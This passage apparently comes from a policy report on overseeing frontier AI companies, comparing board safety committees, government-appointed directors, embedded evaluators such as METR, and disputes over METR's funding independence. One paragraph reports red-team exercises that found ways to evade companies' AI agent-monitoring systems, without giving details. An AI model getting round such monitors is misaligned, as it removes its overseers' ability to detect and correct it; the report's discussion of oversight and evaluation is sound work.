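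A state law would also be easy to avoid. The state where a company is incorporated sets the rules for its board, so if only Delaware required safety committees, a company could reincorporate in Texas or Nevada. A federal law or a stock-exchange rule would be harder to avoid, although an exchange's rule would not apply to private companies.

Fan and Nguyen model their committee on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. The federal regulation they cite mainly requires companies to disclose whether they have these committees, but audit committees offer a stronger precedent. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led to rules that require nearly all listed companies, including those with a controlling shareholder, to have an audit committee of independent directors. That committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, so executives can't dismiss an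 auditor for being too strict. Neither the accord's committee clause nor Fan and Nguyen's proposal explicitly gives a safety committee the same power over the people who test the company's models.

### Fannie Mae's presidential directors

McDonnell and Rozenshtein's proposal goes further, because government regulators would choose one or a few of the directors. The United States has tried something similar at Fannie Mae, a company that buys home loans from lenders. Congress created Fannie Mae in 1938 and turned it into a shareholder-owned company in 1968, but the president kept the right to appoint five of its eighteen directors, while shareholders elected the other thirteen.

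The president's five directors held 28% of the seats and needed five more votes to win when the whole board was present. They served one-year terms and owed the company the same duties as the other directors. The law required at least one of them to come from each of home building, mortgage lending and real estate, so three of the five seats went to industries that benefited when Fannie Mae bought more loans. Only one seat had to go to someone with a record of representing consumers or communities, or of working on housing for low-income families.

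In 2006 Fannie Mae's regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, reported that the company had overstated its income and capital by an estimated $10.6 billion. It concluded that the board had failed to stay sufficiently informed or to act independently of Franklin Raines, the chairman and chief executive. Presidential appointees had sat on the board until 2004, but their presence did not prevent the failure. The regulator criticised the board as a whole, so its conclusion does not show that the president's directors did worse than those elected by shareholders.

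President George W. Bush stopped filling the presidentially appointed seats on Fannie Mae's board in 2004, and Congress abolished them in 2008. Critics had worried that the appointments encouraged investors to think the government would rescue the company if it got into trouble. A government-appointed director at an AI company could similarly mislead customers into thinking the government had approved its models.

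Fannie Mae is a poor test of what a well-designed public seat could achieve, because its appointees served short terms and the law required most of them to have industry backgrounds. A regulator could appoint an AI safety researcher for five years and provide technical staff. The precedent does suggest that legislators should worry about eligibility rules, because requiring "experience in the AI industry" could have the same effect as requiring a mortgage lender.

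| Arrangement | Who appoints | Seats | Powers | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company's own board | One committee, with no set size | Receives reports and is meant to ensure fixes | Nobody can enforce it |
| Fan and Nguyen's proposal | The company, under its usual election rules | 3 | Recommends safety rules and requires audits | Cost to start-ups |
| McDonnell and Rozenshtein's proposal | Government regulators | One or a few, but not a majority | A director's ordinary vote and access to information | Regulators may know less than the company |
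| Fannie Mae until 2008 | The US president | 5 of 18 | A director's ordinary vote and access to information | Did not prevent a major accounting failure |

### Evaluators inside the company

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on each frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not others did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

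Anthropic chose METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on October 15 that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, the company can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information, and details of a model's architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

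Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. METR was the only organisation in the top tier.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, observed that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

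Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce, another of the four, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. thezvi notes that METR's assessment of OpenAI's largest training run is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. He also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

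OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. But employees may hesitate to talk, because OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. All three criticised the new terms.

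| | Safety director | METR's team at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Board papers and answers to their questions | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk staff do | Selected models, data and records within an agreed scope |
| What they can decide | One vote, or more influence through a committee | Nothing | Nothing |
| What they can publish | Very little, because of confidentiality | Their findings, with limited redactions | Varies, with extra limits on interviews and internal models |
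| Who pays them | The company | METR's donors | METR's donors in METR's case |

Evaluators can find problems that a part-time director would almost certainly miss. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March also found several. A director who received only management's summary might have learned that a monitoring system existed but not how it could be evaded.

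Directors can act on what evaluators find. In the earlier seven-seat example, three safety directors with hostile colleagues could pass a costly measure only 34% of the time. If an evaluator's report raised each colleague's probability of support from 0.1 to 0.3, the measure would pass 76% of the time. Publishing the findings adds outside pressure, since directors who ignore them must explain themselves to investors, customers and regulators. These benefits depend on evaluators being free to report bad news and on people believing them.

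### The dispute over METR's independence

Two days after Amodei's proposal, the writer Kevin Bass claimed in a post on X that METR depended financially on Anthropic's success and was "on Anthropic's payroll" (Bass, 2026). He called for a congressional investigation.

Bass claimed that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, had put Anthropic stock now worth more than $7.7 billion into his foundation, Good Ventures. He also claimed that the foundation was the main funder of a network of organisations that included METR. He argued that METR could not risk damaging Anthropic, because METR's funders would lose much of their wealth if the company failed.

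Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the allegations without verifying them, but found support for part of the story. Forbes had reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into an unnamed nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and later estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth $7.7 billion. Bass's figure therefore appears to treat Forbes's upper limit as the actual stake. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing does not name Anthropic.

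Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him "no personal benefit". That answers the charge of personal greed, but not that the foundation's grantees benefit when the shares rise. Alexander Berger, head of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Coefficient is legally separate from Good Ventures, but Good Ventures is its founding partner. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

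The claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll conflicts with METR's stated policy. METR's *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it free access to their models. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) adds that METR refuses donations from the AI companies it evaluates and from their employees. METR announced in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its funders include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Pew Charitable Trusts and organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on AI safety.

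Bass's conclusion rests on how much of METR's money comes from donors whose wealth depends on Anthropic, and nobody has publicly established that figure. METR could help settle the question by publishing how much it receives from each major funder. Even if Bass is right about the money, METR has a less direct interest in Anthropic's share price than a director who owns Anthropic stock, and stock-exchange rules allow independent directors to own stock in their companies.

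METR's social ties are better documented. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable relationships could not legally audit a company. METR is also close to OpenAI. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which was led by Paul Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's SSC. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI.

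Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and METR's right to publish without approval addresses some of the criticism, but not the objection that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, and their regulator can issue orders and impose penalties. METR would have to rely on the bad publicity Anthropic would suffer for expelling it.

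If the charter gave a board committee the audit committee's power to hire and dismiss outside examiners, it could be harder for management to expel them. At Anthropic, management would then need the agreement of the safety and risk committee to end METR's access. The trust elected both members of that committee.
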